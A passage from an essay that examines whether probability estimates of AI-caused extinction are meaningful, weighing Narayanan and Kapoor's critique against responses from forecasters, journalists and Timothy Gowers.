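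Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, defended using very uncertain estimates. Their example was a study that gave a 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.001 to 7 per cent for the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They thought such a high upper bound should draw more attention to the danger, not less. That is reasonable if the evidence really allows for a probability of 7 per cent, but it would be a poor general rule, because anyone could make a danger seem urgent just by knowing very little about it.

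They also pointed out that some uses of a probability require more accuracy than others. Calculating whether a policy is worth its cost requires a fairly accurate estimate, while deciding which of two dangers to study first requires only a ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies most strongly to the cost calculation.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser proposed judging confidence separately from probability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite them in support and say that AI forecasts do badly on two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three tests: a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. But low confidence alone doesn't mean that a government should ignore a probability, since it could also be a reason to fund research or choose measures that are easy to reverse. The distinction therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the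 one in the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

### Speculative risks

When Narayanan and Kapoor restated their typology in 2025, they replaced Sherlock Holmes with poker as the example of deduction. They also added a distinction between "epistemic" and "stochastic" uncertainty, which is close to the old one between epistemic and aleatory probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if research might show that it was zero all along. By this definition, the asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled which. Catastrophic misalignment of AI is also a speculative risk by this definition. Nuclear war is not, because a 10 per cent risk of it in the next decade would mostly reflect how unpredictable events are, and further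 study would remove little of that uncertainty.

This doesn't match their 2024 categories. YR4 was speculative, but its 2 per cent probability was calculated from measured positions and the laws of motion, so it can be defended to a sceptic with a model. Nuclear war isn't speculative in their sense, yet nobody has a good reference class or a precise model for it. Calling AI risk speculative therefore adds no reason to distrust its probability. It does suggest that research is worth funding, as the 2025 paper recommends. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims, one of which is that we can set speculative risks aside.

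### The argument in 2026

Estimates of the probability of extinction reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure only sounds scientific. She also paraphrased it as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years before the end of Hubinger's decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, treated such figures as made up.

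According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside AI companies can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who means "I have no idea" may give the same number as someone who has weighed the evidence and would bet at nine to one. Lohn's separate figures for and against a catastrophe would distinguish the two.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and argues that these probabilities are unfalsifiable by nature. If someone says 30 per cent, neither survival nor extinction would prove them wrong. This is Reichenbach's argument about a single throw of a die, and it also applies to a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. The institute accepts forecasts of elections and ceasefires because they belong to long series that can be used to test a forecaster's reliability. Its objection is therefore the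 lack of a relevant track record, as in the 2024 essay. It does name older writers, including Graunt, Hájek and Knight. It takes Knight to mean that uncertainty can't be expressed as a number, a reading that Langlois and Cosgel reject.

Some people now use probabilities of extinction without claiming to know the total probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, partly because he didn't know how worried to be. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) repeats an argument for the institute, which is that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

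That is correct if 0.1 per cent means a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 3 per cent to 2.9 per cent. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, the saving is about 250,000 lives with the AI experts' median of 3 per cent and about 31,000 with the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Gowers's version avoids the choice between medians but requires an estimate of how much the work would change the risk. In 2024 a reader of AI Snake Oil had made the related objection that a policymaker needs to know what difference a policy would make, while a single probability of doom already includes a guess about which policies people will adopt.
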